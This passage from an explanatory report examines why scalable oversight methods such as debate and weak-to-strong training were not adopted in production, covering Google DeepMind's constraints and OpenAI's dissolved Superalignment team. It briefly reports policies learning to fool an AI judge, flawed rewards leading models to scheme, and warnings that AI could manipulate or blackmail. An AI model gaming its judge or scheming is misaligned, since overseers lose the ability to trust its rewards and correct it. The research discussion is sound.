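Michael also said that it is hard to reduce the risk of the investment in advance. If debate becomes competitive only after a company has spent heavily on it, a small trial will look disappointing whether or not the method would eventually work. A team choosing between projects would find it easier to fund one whose early results predict its later ones.

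### Implementation at Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah's account of Google DeepMind suggests that even a method that needs few resources might have to wait. He told 80,000 Hours that the company has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking several languages. A change meant to improve one has unexpected effects on others. He said the company cares about safety but can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

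Wiblin's summary of the interview condenses this to "The bottleneck is implementation, not ideas" and mentions hundreds of constraints. Shah's own wording was more limited. When explaining whom his safety team wanted to hire, he said, "We have a lot of ideas, we know what we need to do", and "Implementing it ends up being harder". He did not mention debate there. His remarks are good evidence that safety work has to wait to be included in Gemini, but they don't establish that debate was ever part of the work waiting.

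Shah also said that monitors, tests and new datasets are relatively easy safety methods for a company to adopt, although even a dataset can make a model worse at something unrelated. Filters outside the model are easier to update than its weights. He advised researchers to report how much computing power a method needs, any delay for users and how many teams would have to cooperate, and to use the simplest method that solves the problem.

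Debate adds no delay when the released model answers a user, because the opponent is no longer involved. It does badly on most of the other requirements. It changes the weights, uses more compute and takes more work to run than an AI judge alone. Kenton and colleagues measured its effect on mathematics problems, so a product team would still have to test how it affects Gemini's other abilities. AI feedback had to meet similar requirements, but it began as a change to one set of labels.

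This explanation is strongest if a company treats debate as a safety measure competing for the few places available in the training pipeline. Developers often make expensive and disruptive changes to training when they expect a more capable model.

### Whether a better reward pays for itself

Debate could be one of those changes. A reply to Stein-Perlman's post argues that developers train models to do something useful, and that a model trained on a flawed reward is less useful than it could have been. The writer considers this the most important reason to work on scalable oversight. If that is right, a developer should pay for debate for the same reason it pays for better data.

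Shah apparently wrote a further reply, partly agreeing but giving more weight to the possibility that bad rewards make models scheme. The reply adds that better training could let a smaller model do the same work. That saving would recur, because a developer trains a model once but pays to run it for every user. If a model costs $500 million a year to run, better training that cuts this by 5% saves $25 million a year. But no customer pays directly for a lower risk of scheming, so a product budget would probably undervalue that benefit.

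Developers do sometimes pay for complicated ways to improve a reward, as DeepSeek did with its meta-verifier and repeated checks of each proof. But DeepSeek could tell whether the money was well spent by counting the competition problems its model solved.

A team that proposes debate for fuzzy tasks can't show its benefit by counting correct answers. The easiest number to get is the judge's score, but this rises faster under plain RLAIF as the policy learns to fool the judge. A manager who compared the two runs by reward would therefore wrongly choose RLAIF.

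Expert review could correct this, but large effects would be much cheaper to detect than small ones. Suppose experts can mark answers reliably for $2,000 each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 72.6% to 74.7% that Kenton and colleagues found, at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need to mark about 6,800 answers from each version of the model. That would cost roughly $27 million, far more than the debate pipeline in the earlier example. Detecting a fall from 75% to 60%, such as long training against a weak judge might cause, would take only about 150 answers from each version, or $600,000.

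So on fuzzy tasks, the modest gain in peak accuracy is nearly impossible to justify internally. Protection against a large decline is affordable to demonstrate, but only if a team lets a plain RLAIF run continue long enough to go wrong. A developer that stops its runs early, or replaces the judge whenever it notices a trick, may never see the decline that debate is supposed to prevent. Its training would be shorter and it would make repeated repairs, but these wouldn't appear in anyone's budget as the cost of a weak judge.

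Weak-to-strong training needs no second player and little human time, so if cost were the main obstacle, developers should have adopted it before the other methods. Anthropic could afford to try it on Claude Sonnet 4, but the trial showed no clear gain, which is a better explanation than cost for why the method stayed out of production.

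## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. The team's members had developed weak-to-strong training and worked on AI critics, and its co-leader Jan Leike was one of the researchers behind recursive reward modelling. These methods may have stayed out of production because OpenAI lost the people who would have put them into use. If so, companies that kept such teams should have got further in using the methods in production, and adoption should have been under way before OpenAI dissolved the team.

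### The plan of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Leike. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined them. That group was already training AI systems to assist human evaluators, so this line of research began before Superalignment.

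The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining research. The plan had three parts:

1. Train the automated researcher. Scalable oversight would provide a training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and research on generalisation would help control what the model does on tasks that people can't supervise.
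2. Check its alignment by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

Leike explained the plan to Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He gave debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification as typical examples of scalable oversight. He expected the first automated researcher to work on aligning a better version of itself, which would then tackle harder problems.

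Leike also said that the automated researcher wouldn't have to compete in the market. A company that makes its chatbot safer but noticeably less capable may lose customers, and researchers call that loss of capability an alignment tax. An internal research system only has to be useful to its owner, so he thought OpenAI could accept a higher alignment tax on it. A training method could therefore have met the team's needs and still have reduced capability too much for use in ChatGPT.

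Other teams at OpenAI remained responsible for the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling new methods up to deployment. Even if the Superalignment team had developed a successful method, people outside the team would have had to put it into a product.

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", spread over four years. This was a lot by the standards of alignment research, but it was a fixed amount. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would get 20, or five a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI then used 200 units in 2025, the team's five would be 2.5% of that year's total.

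The team apparently didn't know how to do this calculation. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

Kahn, who writes for Fortune, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%, however one counted. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said this stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

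The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports part of the sources' account. The claims about refused requests and the broken promise come only from the anonymous sources.

### What the team published

Three papers contain the main published work on supervision by members of the team. Leike was a co-author of each.

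| Date | Subject | State of the team |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Weak-to-strong training (Burns and colleagues) | Five months old |
| June 2024 | CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues) | Dissolved a month earlier |
| July 2024 | Prover-verifier games (Kirchner and colleagues) | Dissolved two months earlier |

None of these papers trained models to debate each other or tested amplification. OpenAI may have had unpublished work on both, but nothing public suggests the team was about to give either method to the people who trained ChatGPT.

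Of this work, CriticGPT came closest to production. After dissolving the team, OpenAI announced a plan to give labellers similar critics, so the dissolution didn't immediately end the company's interest in the research.

### May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. Sutskever did not criticize the company's safety work in his public farewell. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "that is both safe and beneficial".

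Leike was much more critical. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and had "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a post that collects his statements. He complained that products had taken precedence over safety culture.

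OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it was integrating the team more deeply into its other research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said the integration had begun "weeks ago", before the two leaders' departures became public. But Kahn reports that OpenAI didn't tell the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them until after Leike's announcement. Both accounts could be true if managers had begun to move projects before they told everyone.

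Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had more to do. He and Greg Brockman, its president, then described an approach that included rigorous testing and close attention to feedback from real systems. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. If he was right, compute wasn't the only reason weak-to-strong training lost support, since it was meant to supervise models that didn't exist yet.

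In November 2023, Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who returned within days. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never came back to work and had no part in directing the team after that. They regarded him as the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the compute shortage then got worse. Another said it had existed from the beginning, and if so, Sutskever's absence can't fully explain it.

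### Where the people and the research went

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, but he too had left by late August. Fortune (2024) listed him among those who had left, along with Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. William Saunders had left earlier. OpenAI had therefore lost the first authors on its 2022 paper on self-critiquing models, its weak-to-strong paper and its paper on prover-verifier games.

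Leike joined Anthropic the month he left OpenAI. His new team worked on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, which had all been part of the Superalignment plan. Leike and Burns co-authored Anthropic's 2025 work on training models without a supervisor's labels. In 2026, Claude agents at Anthropic searched for better weak-to-strong methods. These agents were an early version of the automated researcher that the OpenAI team had planned to build.

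Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki replaced him as OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI went on to create, dissolve and reorganise other safety teams, but most of them did different work:

- *Mission alignment.* OpenAI created this team in September 2024 to promote its mission that AGI should benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees.
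- *AGI Readiness.* Rosie Campbell, who then left OpenAI, testified that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve this team. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, she said that it would disband Superalignment at the same time. OpenAI's own statements from May 2024 make the earlier date more reliable, though some part of the group may have kept the name.
- *Preparedness.* This team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

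*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, August 2026) cited a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had just left. Frequent changes like these probably make it harder to finish projects that need several teams to cooperate for a year or more. But the press reports don't mention debate or weak-to-strong training, so they don't establish that either method suffered.

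OpenAI kept the goal of automated alignment research after the team ended. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) under the same title, Pachocki writes that OpenAI has steered progress partly towards automated alignment researchers. According to a paraphrase in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), the company held back from a further advance in mathematics to save compute for this work. The article gives no amount, so it can't be compared with the promise of 2023. Pachocki also wrote, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

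### Companies that kept their teams

If the end of Superalignment explains why nobody adopted these methods, companies that kept similar teams should have gone further. They did go further in research:

| Company | Alignment research after May 2024 | Closest public step towards production |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spread across other teams | A plan to give labellers critics like CriticGPT |
| Anthropic | Continued, with recruits from Superalignment | A weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4 |
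| Google DeepMind | Continued | Debate training of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has documented using debate, amplification or weak-to-strong training for a released model. Anthropic is the more informative case because it hired several of the people OpenAI lost. It had Leike as a sponsor, a team with time for the work, and the ability to experiment on production infrastructure, but its trial on Claude Sonnet 4 still brought no clear gain. Anthropic therefore had a technical reason not to adopt the method, separate from the loss of OpenAI's team.

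The comparison is limited to three companies, and an unannounced production use at any of them would change the result. The companies also follow each other's work. OpenAI made RLHF famous with InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and if it had shown that debate improved a product, others might have copied it. OpenAI's failure to adopt debate could therefore explain why the other two didn't adopt it. But Anthropic adopted constitutional AI without waiting for OpenAI, and Google DeepMind trained a model with debate even though no product had set a precedent.

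Axios reported in 2024 that Google and Meta had also reorganised in ways that scattered the work of their safety and responsibility teams. But Google DeepMind's research on debate continued, so a reorganisation somewhere in a company doesn't necessarily end a particular line of work.

### The order of events

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all date from 2018. By May 2024 developers had had about six years to adopt them, and none had documented production use. So the dissolution can explain, at most, why the situation didn't change during the next two and a half years.

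The dates are less useful for weak-to-strong training, which was only five months old when the team ended. Nobody would have expected it in a released model by then, so its absence then is no evidence either way.

The team's deadline also weakens the explanation. The team had until mid-2027 to solve its problem, and it first wanted to train a model to do research inside the company. Even if OpenAI had kept the team and delivered all the chips it promised, the plan would still have allowed ChatGPT to be trained without debate as of October 2026.

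### AI feedback at OpenAI

OpenAI continued to use AI judges in training after the team disbanded. In July 2024 it described rule-based rewards, in which a model checks an answer against specific rules, such as whether a refusal includes an apology, and the results contribute to the reward. In December 2024 it described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies and uses an AI judge with access to those policies.

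So OpenAI still had the will and the staff to change how it trained models to make them safer. It made these changes to address existing problems, such as when a model should refuse a request. The Superalignment team had researched methods for supervising future models, and after the team was gone, it is less clear who at OpenAI was responsible for developing those methods and had the authority to get compute for them.

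This comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the dissolution, because AI feedback was easier to adopt and had been part of OpenAI's safety work before Superalignment existed. A company could keep using a simple method with little support even if a more demanding one needed a dedicated team.

### What the loss can explain

The dissolution probably delayed the research. The obvious next step after the weak-to-strong paper was to train a policy against a reward model built from weak labels. Some of the people best placed to do this then moved to other employers, where they needed new code, models and colleagues. Anthropic reported its trial on Claude Sonnet 4 more than two years after the original paper. Nobody can say how much of that gap the moves caused, and an earlier trial might have produced the same disappointing result.

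OpenAI's refusals to provide compute may have done more damage than the team's dissolution, since they began earlier. A team that can't get chips for its experiments has trouble showing that a compute-intensive method works at scale. Superalignment may also have faced strong competition for chips from reasoning models. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up these models. That was around the time it announced Superalignment. Reasoning models became a major product, and training them would have needed many of the same chips, although Pachocki doesn't connect them to Superalignment.

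The shortage and the dissolution could both have happened because OpenAI's leaders had decided that research on future models was a low priority. If so, they would have refused the team's requests, done little to preserve it after its own leaders left, and had no interest in a costly production trial. Formally keeping the team open would then have made little difference to adoption. Leike's complaints fit this possibility, since they were about the company's priorities while the team still existed.

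OpenAI lost the team's leaders, its sponsor and its separate budget at almost the same time, so its history alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. The evidence that the dissolution mattered would be much stronger if there were a record of OpenAI cancelling a planned production trial in 2024, or if the engineers who trained ChatGPT testified that they had been waiting for a method from the team. The public accounts from May 2024 instead describe researchers who couldn't get enough chips for their research.
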